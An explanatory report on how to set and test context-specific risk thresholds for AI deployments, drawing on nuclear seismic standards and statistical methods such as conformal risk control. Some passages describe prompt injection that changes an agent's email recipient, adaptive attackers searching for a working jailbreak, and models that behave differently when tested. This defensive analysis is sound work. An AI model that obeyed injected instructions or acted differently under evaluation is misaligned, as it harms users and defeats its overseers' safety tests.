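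4. Calculate how many times as likely the design earthquake may be as the failure target.
5. Multiply the target by this number, and read the matching shaking from the hazard curve.

For a standard that aims for 1%, the number in the fourth step is:

> exp(2.33kσ − k²σ²/2)

Here k is the steepness of the hazard curve, equal to 1/log₁₀(AR), and σ is the spread in the part's strength. With a σ of 0.4 and a target of 1 in 100,000, a site with a slope ratio of 2 needs a design earthquake with a yearly chance of about 1 in 11,000, while a site with a ratio of 3 needs one with a yearly chance of about 1 in 20,000.

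The procedure works with any standard that states its intended chance of failure, so engineers don't have to derive a new factor for each. But when that chance isn't 1%, the printed adjustment formula appears to have its sign reversed, which would let engineers use a milder earthquake with a weaker standard. Talaat and Coman's shorter version, which calculates a factor directly, adjusts in the right direction.

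These nuclear formulas also have a loophole, because an engineer can lower the calculated risk by claiming that a part's strength is more uncertain. The formulas fix the load at which the part has a 1% chance of failing, so greater uncertainty implies that a typical part is stronger. In Kennedy's calculations for a slope ratio of 3, raising the spread from 0.30 to 0.45 lowered the required design factor from 0.98 to 0.78. Hashemi and colleagues write that cruder analysis quite commonly leads to a lower requirement, which gives engineers a reason not to investigate a site thoroughly.

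The AI margin formula avoids this problem because it starts from the measured score, so a larger measurement error always widens the margin. The problem would return if a rule held a pessimistic score fixed, such as a capability the developer is 99% sure the system doesn't exceed, and calculated the average risk from it. A developer could then slightly lower its calculated risk in all three invented contexts by claiming a larger measurement error.

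The nuclear standard has a second check that AI developers could copy. A part must have no more than about a 1% chance of failing at the level of shaking it is designed for, and no more than about a 10% chance at 1.5 times that level. The second limit guards against a part that performs well up to the design level and then fails suddenly. The equivalent for AI would be to estimate the risk at a capability somewhat above the permitted level, in case the tests underestimate what the model can do.

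### Sorting contexts into tiers

A developer can sort contexts into a few tiers instead of working out an exact risk curve for each one. It finds the widest margin that any context in a tier could need and applies that margin to the whole tier. Under the margin formula, the widest margin always belongs to the context with either the steepest or the least steep risk curve, so the developer has to check only those two.

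American nuclear engineers sort equipment and structures into five seismic design categories according to what would happen if they failed. Budnitz lists a target for each category.

| Category | Consequence of failure for the public | Yearly chance of unacceptable performance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No radioactive or toxic release | Below 1 in 1,000 |
| 2 | Exposure too small to require a health warning | Below 4 in 10,000 |
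| 3 | No health effects expected, but emergency plans may be necessary | About 1 in 10,000 |
| 4 | Possible long-term illness for someone at the site boundary for two hours | About 4 in 100,000 |
| 5 | Possible death of someone at the site boundary for two hours | About 1 in 100,000 |

The nuclear standard covers only categories 3 to 5. The targets for categories 1 and 2 are estimates of what ordinary building codes achieve. The categories allow more frequent failures where the harm is smaller, so the probability of failure is not the same everywhere. A developer whose contexts differ in severity could choose targets using such categories and choose margins using a second set of classes based on steepness.

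Engineers find tiers easy to use. In *Design and Evaluation Guidelines for Department of Energy Facilities*, Kennedy, Short and colleagues (1990) defined four categories of facility, from ordinary buildings to highly hazardous plants. They expressed the goals as probabilities but wrote the design procedures as fixed rules close to normal practice, so that most engineers could follow them.

IEC 61508, an international standard for electronic safety systems, uses four *safety integrity levels*. For a safety function such as an automatic shutdown, which acts only when something goes wrong, level 1 covers systems that fail between once in 10 and once in 100 demands. Each higher level is ten times stricter, so level 4 covers failures between once in 10,000 and once in 100,000 demands. Higher levels also require more rigorous design and testing, partly because software mistakes don't occur at random,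 whereas mechanical breakdowns often do.

Suppose that pressure in a tank becomes dangerous once every five years, and the yearly chance of an explosion must not exceed 1 in 10,000. The shutdown system may then fail at most once in 2,000 demands, which is within level 3. But level 3 also includes systems that fail almost once in 1,000 demands, which would allow nearly twice the permitted risk. An engineer who knew only a system's level would have to choose level 4 to be sure of meeting the target.

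Broad classes also make some AI thresholds stricter than necessary. If one class covers every context with a steepness between 1 and 2, its margin has to be the chatbot's 4.73 units. The agent's risk is then about 1/78 of the target, and its users lose 2.18 units of capability that they could safely have had. Splitting the class at a steepness of 1.4 reduces the worst overprotection from a factor of 78 to about 6. If the undivided class also included the research tool, the tool's calculated risk would be less than 1/200,000 of the target.

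People who want a looser limit will argue about which category a context belongs in. According to Budnitz, the owner of a nuclear facility would normally choose its category, but the Nuclear Regulatory Commission has made that choice itself for vital parts of power plants. AI developers have a similar conflict of interest if they classify their own products, particularly when a profitable product is close to the boundary between categories.

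### Keeping one capability level and varying the safeguards

Once a model exists, a developer may prefer to offer it everywhere and protect it differently in each context. The procedure produces a floor under the safeguards:

1. Choose one capability level for all contexts.
2. Estimate the yearly risk in each context at that level with the existing safeguards.
3. Divide each risk by P* to find how much the developer has to reduce it.
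4. Add safeguards, and test whether they provide that reduction.

The 2005 nuclear standard does something similar for categories 3 and 4. Both start from shaking with a yearly chance of 4 in 10,000. The design rules must make failure 4 times rarer than that for category 3 and 10 times rarer for category 4. Budnitz notes that the starting level is somewhat arbitrary, since stricter design rules can compensate for starting from milder shaking. Engineers generally avoid designing for a very rare earthquake with little conservatism, because they know too little about how unusually weak parts behave.

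In the invented AI example, the developer might give all three contexts the research tool's margin of 1.65 units.

| Context | Yearly risk before extra safeguards | Reduction needed | Reduction needed if capability rises by one unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 21.7 in 10,000 | 22 times | 59 times |
| Agent | 6.1 in 10,000 | 6 times | 45 times |
| Research tool | 1.0 in 10,000 | None | 55 times |

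To reach the target, the chatbot's extra safeguards would have to stop about 95% of the failures that would otherwise occur, and the agent's about 84%. The research tool needs no extra safeguards for now. But if the developer replaces its model with one that is one unit more capable, the tool will need almost as large a reduction in failures as the chatbot. Safeguards can therefore become inadequate fastest in steep contexts.

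The weak point in the calculation is the estimate of how much the safeguards reduce risk, especially when a developer combines several. If identity checks cut attacks to a quarter and a classifier stops 82% of attacks, the two together would reduce the chatbot's risk by a factor of about 22, provided they fail independently. They may well not, because the identity checks will mostly deter the least determined attackers, and those who remain may be better at getting past the classifier.

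### Comparing the methods

| Method | Data needed | Ease of audit | Scope for gaming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct inversion | The risk curve on both sides of the limit and the range of measurement errors | Hard, because an auditor has to rebuild the calculation | Large, because there are many inputs to choose favorably |
| Context factor | A reference point, the local steepness and the measurement error | Moderate, with a few numbers and a published formula | Moderate, mainly through the steepness and the error |
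| Tiers | Enough to place each context in a class | Easy, once the classes exist | Mostly at the boundaries between classes |
| Varied safeguards | The risk at one capability level and the effect of each safeguard | Moderate, because outsiders can repeat the attacks | Large if the developer chooses the attacks |

Direct inversion uses the most information and, with good data, gives the most accurate limit, but it also places the greatest demands on whoever has to approve the result. Budnitz discusses the nuclear equivalent, in which designers may choose any design if they can prove that the plant meets its target. He warns that a design nobody can analyze well enough should not be approved, and in 2010 he thought that neither design nor analysis was advanced enough to make the approach feasible. His objection applies more strongly to AI, because AI risk estimates are much weaker than those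 for nuclear plants.

Tiers shift the work from the developer to the rule-writers, who have to show that every member of each class will meet the target. Budnitz adds that rule-writers without an explicit target have to be extra conservative to compensate, because they can't show that a particular design is safe enough. Most current AI thresholds don't state a probability, so the people who set them have to compensate in the same way.

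A developer can combine these methods. The 2005 nuclear standard uses a category to set the target, a factor to correct for the site, and fixed design rules to provide the rest of the protection. Similarly, an outside body could assign each AI deployment context to a category based on the severity of a failure, and the developer could publish its estimates of steepness and measurement error. Safeguards tested by outsiders could then provide the remaining risk reduction. Auditors would have only a few numbers to check for each context, but they would still need to know how the developer estimated the steepness.

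## How much testing does a context-specific threshold need?

To show with 95% confidence that a system fails less than once in 10,000 trials, a developer needs about 30,000 independent trials without a failure. Showing this for ten contexts at once takes about 53,000 trials in each. A weaker guarantee, which holds only on average, takes about 10,000 per context. All these figures assume the tests resemble real use.

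### Tests with no failures

If a system fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, it gets through n trials without a failure with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. To rule out a failure rate of p or higher, the developer needs enough trials that a system this bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

> (1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05)/ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and, for small p, ln(1 − p) is about −p. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, the exact number of clean trials is 29,956. For higher rates, *R-BED* (2026), a framework for evaluating AI systems, lists 29 clean trials for 1 in 10, 299 for 1 in 100, and 2,995 for 1 in 1,000.

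With ten contexts, if each test has a 5% chance of passing a system that is too risky, the chance of at least one such mistake could be as high as 50%. To keep the total at 5%, the developer can allow each test only a 0.5% chance. This adjustment, called a Bonferroni correction, works even if the errors in different contexts are related. Each context then needs ln(200)/p trials, or about 53,000, for a total of about 530,000.

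Good systems often fail such tests too. A system that fails once in 100,000 trials fails a tenth as often as the target allows, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000. If the system did this well in all ten contexts, the developer would expect about five failures in the 530,000 trials and would have a 0.5% chance of seeing none. A longer test that tolerates a few failures therefore makes sense. Allowing one failure in a single context raises the requirement from 30,000 trials to about 47,400.

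Developers also tend to fix a failure when they find one and then test again. If the fixes don't work, a system with a true failure rate of exactly 1 in 10,000 has a 5% chance of passing each test, and a 40% chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) offers a method that stays valid however often the developer checks the results. It gives an upper bound on the chance that the next session will reveal a kind of failure nobody has seen yet, and the developer can stop when that bound is low enough. The method doesn't bound how often known failures recur, so it is useful only if the developer has dealt with those.

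These figures are per trial, whereas a risk target is usually per year. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 payments a year and every failure is serious. A yearly risk of 1 in 10,000 then allows one failure in 10 million payments, and showing that the agent meets this limit would take 30 million trials without a failure. If only one failure in 1,000 is serious, 30,000 trials are enough, but the result depends on an estimate of that share. If the same share of its failures were serious, a chatbot with a million requests a year would need 1,000 times as many trials as the agent to show that it meets the same yearly target.

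Current safety benchmarks are much smaller than this. AdvBench, for example, has 520 harmful prompts. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) calculates that a clean result on AdvBench is enough to rule out a failure rate of 1 in 100. But such a result barely helps to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 2,000, because a system with the higher rate is 77% as likely to produce a clean result as one with the lower rate.

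### Conformal risk control

A developer that is choosing how strict a safeguard should be has to compare several settings, not just test one. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, give a rule for this. It needs a held-out sample, meaning cases that played no part in building the system, and a loss for each case that never rises as the setting becomes stricter. The developer then picks the least strict setting for which:

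> n/(n + 1) × (average loss) + B/(n + 1) ≤ target

Here n is the number of cases and B is the largest loss that any case could have.

In an invented example, a monitor gives each of an agent's payments a suspicion score, and a person reviews every payment that scores above a cutoff. The loss is 1 if a forged payment goes through and 0 otherwise. The developer has 999 past payments and wants forgeries to succeed in at most 1% of cases.

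| Cutoff for review | Forgeries that go through | Left side of the rule |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 31 | 3.2% |
| 0.6 | 14 | 1.5% |
| 0.4 | 8 | 0.9% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.3% |

The rule selects 0.4. A cutoff of 0.2 would also meet the target, but it would send more payments to the reviewers.

The B/(n + 1) term accounts for the next payment, whose loss isn't known yet. Suppose the developer could include that payment in the sample and choose the least strict setting at which all n + 1 losses average no more than the target. If the payments are exchangeable, meaning their order carries no information, the new one is equally likely to be any of the n + 1, so its expected loss equals their average. Since the developer can't see the new payment's loss, the rule uses the worst possible loss, B, in its place. This can only make the chosen setting stricter, and a stricter setting can't increase the loss.

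The same term sets a minimum sample size. With B = 1 and a target of 1 in 10,000, the rule requires 1/(n + 1) ≤ 1/10,000 even if every observed loss is zero, so n must be at least 9,999. With fewer cases, no setting passes and the rule defaults to the strictest one, such as having a person review every payment.

*Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control* (Aldirawi and Guo, 2026) proves that this minimum applies to any non-random rule that uses only the sample and assumes nothing about how the losses are distributed. If all 5,000 sampled losses were zero and such a rule chose any setting but the strictest, one of the 5,001 cases (the sample plus the next case) could still have a loss of 1 at that setting. The chance of that case being the next one would be 1 in 5,001, which is already above the target.

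A developer can reduce the minimum number of test cases by limiting the worst possible loss, B. If a loss of 1 stands for $10,000 and the agent can't pay more than $1,000 at a time, B falls to 0.1, and 999 cases are enough to keep the expected loss at or below $1 per payment. The limit has to be enforced, not inferred from the sample, because the largest possible loss may be much larger than any loss in the sample.

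The rule also fails if a stricter setting can increase the loss. For example, reviewers who receive too many payments may start to approve them without reading them. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that the expected loss can then come arbitrarily close to B, whatever the target. They fix this by assigning each setting the highest loss found at that setting or any stricter one. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) instead allows stricter settings to increase the loss, under the weaker requirement that the chosen setting not depend too much on any single case.

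The method works better for setting a minimum standard for safeguards than for setting a limit on capability, because a developer can often replay the same payments at every safeguard cutoff but has to rerun the whole test to measure the capability of each new model.

### Learn then Test

Conformal risk control keeps the risk below the target on average over many possible samples, so a developer with an unlucky sample may exceed it. Angelopoulos and colleagues tried the method on medical images with a target of missing at most 10% of the marked tissue. Over 1,000 random splits of the data, it missed an average of 9.87% of the tissue, with a standard deviation of 1.14 percentage points, so many of the splits probably exceeded 10%.

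*Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) limits the chance of choosing a setting whose risk is above the target. For each setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the risk is above the target. It calculates a p-value, which measures how surprising the test results would be if the hypothesis were true, and keeps only the settings for which the hypothesis can be rejected. With a 5% error limit, there is at least a 95% chance that every setting it keeps meets the target. The method works even if the loss doesn't fall as the setting becomes stricter, and a setting can combine several controls.

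Testing many settings would normally require a correction like the one for ten contexts. With 20 settings, the correction would double the clean trials needed from 30,000 to about 60,000. The developer can avoid it by fixing the order of testing in advance, usually from strictest to least strict, and stopping at the first setting that fails.

The table shows how many trials each method needs for a target of 1 in 10,000, using exact p-values and one setting for Learn then Test.

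| Failures observed | Conformal risk control | Learn then Test, 95% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9,999 | about 30,000 |
| 1 | 19,999 | about 47,400 |
| 2 | 29,999 | about 63,000 |
| 5 | 59,999 | about 105,000 |

A sample of 9,999 trials with no failures therefore meets the target on average, but it gives 95% confidence only that the failure rate is below about 1 in 3,300. For severe harms, meeting the target with 95% confidence seems worth the extra trials, because a developer usually calibrates a given deployment only once and can't rely on errors averaging out over many calibrations.

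### Results on language models

Researchers have applied these methods to language models, but with much looser targets. In *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, Kotte (2026) tested six models on tasks such as finding names in text and answering factual questions, letting the models decline to answer when their confidence was low. At error targets below 20%, the best of three statistical methods could certify only 80 of 716 combinations of model, task and confidence score.

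The main obstacle was that the models made too many mistakes. If a model's average error is μ and the target is α, it has to decline at least (μ − α)/(1 − α) of its cases, even if every case it declines is one it would have got completely wrong. The largest model had an average error of 24% on one name-finding task, so a 10% target required it to decline at least 15.6% of the cases. More test data can't reduce this share, so a developer can calculate it first and find out with little effort whether certification is realistic.

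*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studied AI agents that fill in the fields of a command, such as the recipient and text of an email. An attacker may hide instructions in a web page to change the recipient. The researchers set a separate limit for each kind of field. With a 1% target for recipients and similar fields, their method kept the violation rate between 0% and 0.3% on all six models, whereas methods with a single threshold reached as much as 21.2%. Its utility score was only 9% to 15%, however, compared with up to 43% for the looser methods. The detector in this comparison had partial access to the attacker's text, which a real one wouldn't have.

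### What a pooled average hides

A developer could save effort by testing all contexts together, but this would only guarantee that the average risk meets the target. If 90% of a model's use is as a chatbot, 9% as a company agent and 1% as a security research tool, the average could meet the target even if the risk in security research were far above it.

| Context | Share of use | Failures per 10,000 | Contribution to the average |
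|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 90% | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| Agent | 9% | 1 | 0.09 |
| Research tool | 1% | 40 | 0.40 |
| All uses | 100% | | 0.94 |

The average failure rate meets a target of 1 in 10,000, but the research tool fails 40 times as often as the target allows. If all the failures occurred in the research tool, it could fail at 100 times the target rate. A developer that knew only this average would have to lower it to 1 in a million to be sure that the research tool met the target.

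Rahman and colleagues found an extreme case in one of their benchmarks. A 10% limit on the average left the overall violation rate at 2.9%, but the system let through every recipient or similar field that an attacker had changed.

A threshold based on average error can also fail when the mix of uses changes. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models*, Salem, Pontes and colleagues (2026) calibrated a single threshold for a 10% error rate and then changed the proportions of different kinds of questions. The error rate exceeded 10% in up to 47% of trials.

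### Calibration by group and partial pooling

The direct solution is to apply the selection rule to each context separately, using only cases from that context. Aldirawi and Guo prove that the average guarantee then holds in each one. With a target of 1 in 10,000, each context needs its own 9,999 cases, so ten contexts need almost 100,000. Dividing users by ten yes-or-no characteristics would produce 1,024 groups, which would need more than 10 million cases.

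One way to avoid most of this testing is to calibrate a setting for each characteristic separately and apply the strictest one that covers each user. The guarantee then holds for each characteristic, as long as stricter settings never increase the loss, but it doesn't extend to each combination of characteristics. Some users also get more protection than they need.

Rare contexts may still have too few cases. Rahman and colleagues had 145 to 531 recipient-type fields per model, enough for a 1% target. They had at most 22 fields for passwords and other credentials, so the lowest limit they could guarantee for those averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They therefore combined rare field types into one high-risk group. The guarantee then covers only the group as a whole, so the risk for credentials alone could still exceed the limit.

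Salem and colleagues arrange groups in a tree and use a broader group when a narrow one has too little data or its threshold rejects the case. On one benchmark, this removed all observed violations for two of their three models, although 500 trials without a violation can't rule out a rate of about 0.6%. The share of questions the models answered was 22 to 37 percentage points lower than with a single threshold. On a harder benchmark, one of the two models declined every question and the other still exceeded the limit.

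*Partial pooling* is a compromise between separate and combined estimates. It assumes that similar contexts have similar failure rates, and estimates each context's rate from a weighted mix of its own results and those of the others. If evidence from other contexts counts as 20,000 clean trials, a new context needs only about 10,000 of its own to reach the 30,000 required for a failure rate of 1 in 10,000. *Few Trials, Many Metrics* (2026) reports that, on one group of science questions, a model that shared information between questions got about the same results from 5 attempts per question as from 80.

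Pooling can make an unusually risky context look ordinary. Suppose the other contexts count as 2,000 trials with 2 failures, and a new context has 5 failures in 1,000 trials. The new context's own failure rate is 0.5%, but the pooled estimate is 7 in 3,000, or 0.23%. A developer should therefore pool only contexts it has reason to think are alike, such as two companies that use the same agent with the same tools. According to *Prediction-Powered Smoothing and Validation for Disaggregated AI Evaluation* (2026), how much to pool is still a practical question, and developers need to check the pooled model against data. A context with few trials provides little data for that check.

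### From a small test to a year of use

Some failures are too rare to appear in a test but likely to appear among millions of requests. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) tries to predict these failures by sampling many answers to each prompt, or by calculating the probability of a particular answer directly. A prompt that the model refuses 999 times in 1,000 looks safe in a single trial, but it has a measurable chance of producing a harmful answer, which the paper calls the prompt's *elicitation probability*.

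The forecast has three steps:

1. Measure the elicitation probability p of each test prompt, and convert it to a score, −log(−log p).
2. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to them, with the logarithm of how rare each score is on the other axis.
3. Extend the line to the number of prompts expected in real use, and read off the highest probability that the model is likely to encounter.

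Extreme-value theory, the statistics of rare maximums, gives some reason to expect a straight line at the top of the range.

Jones and colleagues tested this on requests for instructions to make 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. An AI model wrote 100,000 prompts for each type of request, and the researchers used between 100 and 1,000 of them to predict the worst result among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, rising to 86% when the researchers used 900 prompts to predict the worst of 90,000. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical method.

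The forecasts' average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been wrong by a factor of more than 1,000 on average. The forecasts may be accurate enough for a developer to expect a problem in a busy context, but they are too uncertain to show that two contexts have equal risk.

*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) describes another way to reduce the number of samples. The researchers alter a model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often. They sample from this altered version and reweight each answer by how likely the original model would have been to give it. With 500 samples, they could estimate probabilities of a harmful answer of around 1 in 10,000 for a given prompt. A developer would still need to know which prompts people will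 send in each context.

### What breaks the guarantees

Even a large test sample can stop representing the risk when the use changes. If a company opens its payment agent's inbox to everyone, for example, mail from known suppliers is no longer a representative sample. Kotte calibrated models on one dataset and used them on another, and the error rate exceeded its target in 14 of 16 transfers. A method that kept checking the models' answers against the correct ones rightly certified none of the 16, but it requires someone to find out quickly whether each answer was correct.

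*The trials depend on each other.* If 30,000 test prompts are 300 ideas reworded 100 times each, and the model treats every version of an idea alike, the developer has only 300 independent trials. If none fails, they rule out a failure rate above about 1 in 100, rather than 1 in 10,000. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examined developers' reported results of zero or nearly zero. One from OpenAI came from repeated runs of a single task, and one from Anthropic counted whole tasks, each attempted 30 times. Neither number can be used directly in the formula for independent trials.

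A test that finds no failures limits the failure rate only for attacks like those in the test, but a criminal can keep searching for one that works. Someone who tries 10,000 random variations against a system with a 1-in-10,000 failure rate has a 63% chance of success, and the same attack may then work every time. Jones and colleagues leave adaptive attackers out of their forecasts. Kaur recommends testing with better attacks rather than more of them. If an expert team could break 90% of unsafe systems but only 10% of safe ones, one failed attempt by that team would be as strong evidence that a system is safe as about 4,400 prompts without a failure would be that its failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. These percentages are only illustrative, and measuring the real ones would require systems already known to be safe or unsafe. Some models also recognize tests and may behave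 differently in them.

*The failure is too severe to sample.* Nobody can release a pathogen to see how often an epidemic follows, so developers can test only the earlier steps and have to estimate the rest with scenario models. Even in those earlier steps, attacks that get past every safeguard may be too rare to measure directly. Showing that two safeguards together miss less than 1 attack in 10,000 takes about 30,000 clean trials. Showing that each misses less than 1 in 100 takes only 368 clean trials per safeguard, with 95% confidence in both results, but those results establish the combined rate only if the safeguards fail independently. The developer could avoid assuming independence by testing the second safeguard on attacks that had already got past the first. But if the first stops 99% of attacks, collecting 368 of those would take about 37,000 attempts, which is more than testing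 both safeguards together would take.

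## How should uncertainty about the risk curve change the threshold?

A developer unsure of its risk curve usually needs a stricter threshold than its best guess suggests. If its estimates span several orders of magnitude, it should compare the average of the plausible risks with the target, because a fixed percentile can leave out the worst cases. Even the average depends on the shape of the curve where data are sparse, so the developer should also check what happens just beyond the threshold.

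### Chance and lack of knowledge

Suppose 1,000 companies use the same agent, and the developer estimates that each has a 1-in-10,000 chance of a serious failure per year. If every company does run that risk, there will be about one failure every ten years across all of them. But the developer might have reached the same figure because it sees a 10% chance that the agent has a hidden flaw. With the flaw, each company's yearly risk is 1 in 1,000, and without it the risk is practically zero. In that case there will most likely be no failures, but if the flaw exists, there will be about one a year.

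The average risk is the same in both cases, but the remedies differ. Research could find the flaw, so the developer's doubt about it is epistemic uncertainty. If the failures are pure chance, more research won't help, so the developer has to lower the limit or add safeguards.

Test results usually mix differences between tasks with chance variation on the same task. METR defines a model's *time horizon* as the length of task it completes with a given probability, measured by the time a skilled person needs. GPT-5's 50% horizon is about 2 hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that, on tasks that take people between 90 minutes and 3 hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A company that knew only the 50% figure would have to assume that GPT-5 was as likely to fail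 as to succeed on every such task. If the company tested GPT-5 several times on each kind of task, it could avoid assigning the kinds that GPT-5 always fails.

### Errors in level and steepness

An estimated risk curve can have the wrong level, so that the true risk is the same multiple of the estimate at every capability. It can also have the wrong steepness, in which case the error grows with distance from the reference capability. The table applies both errors to the three invented contexts, using the margins meant to give each one a yearly risk of 1 in 10,000.

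| Context | Extra margin if the true level is ten times as high | Risk at the limit if the true steepness is 25% lower |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 2.30 units | 3.1 in 10,000 |
| Agent | 1.15 units | 2.9 in 10,000 |
| Research tool | 0.58 units | 2.2 in 10,000 |

The chatbot is the most sensitive to both errors, because it has the least steep curve and the widest margin.

Noisy capability scores can make a curve look flatter than it is. METR (2026) found this problem in its own plots of a model's success against the time people need to complete each task. It estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. These timing errors make success appear to fall more gradually as tasks get longer, which tends to make the 50% horizon of the best models too long and the 80% horizon too short. One rough correction would cut the 50% figure by about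 30% and raise the 80% figure by about 20%, though METR can't rule out no change or a much larger one. A developer that plots harm against a noisy test score could similarly underestimate how fast risk rises if a model is more capable than its score indicates.

### The mean or the 84th percentile?

The American nuclear standard applies its target to the *mean* probability of failure, averaged over everything the engineers are unsure of. Cruder analysis can therefore lower a design requirement, which is the problem Hashemi and colleagues want to solve.

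One example is a site with a layer of soil over hard rock. The soil amplifies shaking most strongly at one frequency, about 15 cycles per second. Engineers who know little about the soil have to average over many possible frequencies, which spreads the peak out and lowers it. Under the existing rule, the least-studied version of the site had the lowest design load at the peak.

Hashemi and colleagues propose that the 84th percentile of the estimated failure probability should meet the target instead, so that engineers are 84% confident that the true probability is no higher than the target. They put the *log uncertainty* (the standard deviation of the natural logarithm of the estimated probability) at 1.0 to 1.5 for typical sites in the central and eastern United States. The 84th percentile is one standard deviation above the median on the log scale, so it is 2.7 to 4.5 times the median.

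One proposed way to account for uncertainty is to apply a "quality factor" to the design load. At one nuclear plant, this factor would lower the load by 11% for a building that engineers had modelled in detail and raise it by 9.5% for a pump house with a crude model.

Whether a percentile is stricter than a mean depends on how uncertain the estimate is. If the logarithm of the estimate follows a bell curve (a *lognormal* distribution) with log uncertainty u, then:

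> 84th percentile = median × exp(u)
>
> Mean = median × exp(u²/2)

The second line comes from the same averaging that produced the σ term in the margin formula. The two are equal at u = 2, where u = u²/2.

| Log uncertainty (u) | Ratio of the 95th to the 5th percentile | 84th percentile ÷ median | Mean ÷ median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 27 | 2.7 | 1.6 |
| 1.5 | 139 | 4.5 | 3.1 |
| 2.0 | 720 | 7.4 | 7.4 |
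| 3.0 | 19,000 | 20 | 90 |

If both rules use the same target, the percentile rule is stricter than the mean rule when u is below 2 and laxer when u is above 2. At u = 3, a context could meet the target at the 84th percentile even though its mean risk was 4.5 times the target.

Hashemi and colleagues use different targets for the two rules. They calibrate their rule to match the mean rule at an uncertainty they consider reasonable, about 0.8 in their example. An exact percentile rule with that calibration would become laxer than the mean rule above about 1.2, which is inside their typical range. At 1.5 it would allow a mean risk only about 11% above the target, but at 3 it would allow seven times the target.

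Their working formula doesn't have this flaw. It assumes that the ratio of mean to median stays roughly constant, so it keeps getting stricter as uncertainty grows. In the soil example, it allowed a mean yearly failure probability of 1.3 in 100,000 for the best-studied version of the site and 0.73 in 100,000 for the worst-studied. This rewards knowledge, but it counts the same uncertainty twice, once in the mean and again in the penalty. That may be reasonable as an incentive, but the formula is no longer an 84th-percentile rule.

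### What this means for AI estimates

Uncertainty in AI risk estimates can easily be large enough for the choice to matter. In the ransomware model by Murray and colleagues, the 95th percentile was 200 times the 5th, which corresponds to a log uncertainty of about 1.6 if the estimates are lognormal. That model covers only one kind of attack and assumes no safeguards. An estimate for a rarer disaster that included uncertain safeguards could well be above 2.

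Log uncertainty also varies with steepness. Hashemi and colleagues combine its sources with a formula that carries over to AI:

> u² = (log uncertainty in the level)² + k² × (uncertainty in capability)²

Suppose the level has a log uncertainty of 1.0 in all three invented contexts, and the 0.5-unit measurement error is entirely due to lack of knowledge. Then u is 1.1 for the chatbot, 1.4 for the agent and 2.2 for the research tool. If a developer set each limit so that the 84th percentile of risk was 1 in 10,000, the mean risk would be 0.61 in 10,000 for the chatbot, 0.66 for the agent and 1.3 for the research tool, which is about twice the chatbot's.

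A percentile also doesn't reflect how high the risk could be above it. If there is a 90% chance that a context's yearly risk is 1 in a million and a 10% chance that it is 1 in 100, the 84th percentile is 1 in a million, but the mean is about 1 in 1,000. Most people would want a safety rule to account for that 10% chance.

However, a few extreme values can dominate the mean, as they did in the ransomware estimates. At u = 3, half of the mean comes from the highest 0.13% of possible values. Two careful analysts could agree on everything up to the 99th percentile and still disagree about the mean by a factor of two. Even so, the mean seems the better default for AI, since it equals the expected frequency of failure, which the uniform-risk rule is meant to equalize. A developer should also publish how much of its mean comes from the top few percent of values.

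### When nobody knows the shape

The shape of a curve matters most when developers measure common failures and then extrapolate to rare ones. For example, METR put Claude Mythos Preview's 50% horizon at 16 hours or more, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives its 80% horizon as 3 hours and 6 minutes. Extrapolating from these figures to the task length at which the model would succeed 99% of the time requires an assumption about the curve's shape.

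METR fits a logistic curve to success against the logarithm of task length. The horizon at any success rate p is then:

> horizon(p) = 50% horizon × (1/p − 1)^(1/b)

The parameter b measures how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The 50% and 80% horizons imply a b of 0.84, which gives a 99% horizon of about 4 minutes.

A simpler assumption is that a model has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, showed that this fitted METR's earlier data roughly as well. It might hold because a long task is a chain of steps, and failing any step means failing the task. On this assumption, the 99% horizon is about 1/70 of the 50% horizon, or 14 minutes for Mythos Preview.

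Hamilton (2026) fitted a *Weibull* curve, which allows the failure rate to rise or fall as a task goes on. The rate appeared to fall for every model. This persuaded Ord, who gave up his earlier assumption of a constant rate in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A Weibull curve through both of the Mythos Preview points gives about 2 minutes.

| Assumed shape | 99% horizon | 99.99% horizon |
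|---|---|---|
| Constant failure rate, fixed to the 50% point | 14 minutes | 8 seconds |
| Logistic in log time, through both points | 4 minutes | 1 second |
| Weibull, through both points | 2 minutes | 0.2 seconds |

The gap between the highest and lowest estimates grows from sevenfold to about fiftyfold as the permitted failure rate falls from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10,000. The constant-rate curve is the easiest to doubt, since it would put the 80% horizon at over 5 hours. The Weibull and logistic curves are much harder to tell apart. When METR tested different curves on held-out tasks, the Weibull and most of the logistic curves predicted the results about equally well. Ord reports that, with Hamilton's fits, the Weibull's 99% horizon was a twentieth of the logistic one, and he concludes that horizons at this level are "deeply uncertain".

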